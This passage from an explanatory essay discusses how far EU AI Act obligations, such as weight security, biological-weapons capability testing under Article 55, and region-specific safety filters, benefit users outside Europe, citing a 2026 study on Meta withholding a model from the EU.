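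Iradukunda has the better argument on security and testing. When a developer protects its model's weights against theft, customers everywhere benefit, because a thief could use stolen weights anywhere. And if a developer tests whether a model can help with biological weapons and gets a bad result, it can't sensibly ignore that result outside Europe. Christoph's argument is stronger on documentation and on safeguards added after training, because a developer can turn on a filter that blocks certain requests in Paris and leave it off in Texas.

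Companies can also keep a model out of the EU. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that Meta declined to release an advanced model there, citing regulatory uncertainty. The EU's rules may then change where a company releases its model without making the model safer.

Hospitals and banks outside the EU may therefore get some of the benefit of its rules. A hospital in Ohio that uses a model also sold in the EU benefits if the developer tested it more carefully because of Article 55. But the hospital has no right under EU law to see the results, and only the European Commission could penalise the developer for skipping the tests.
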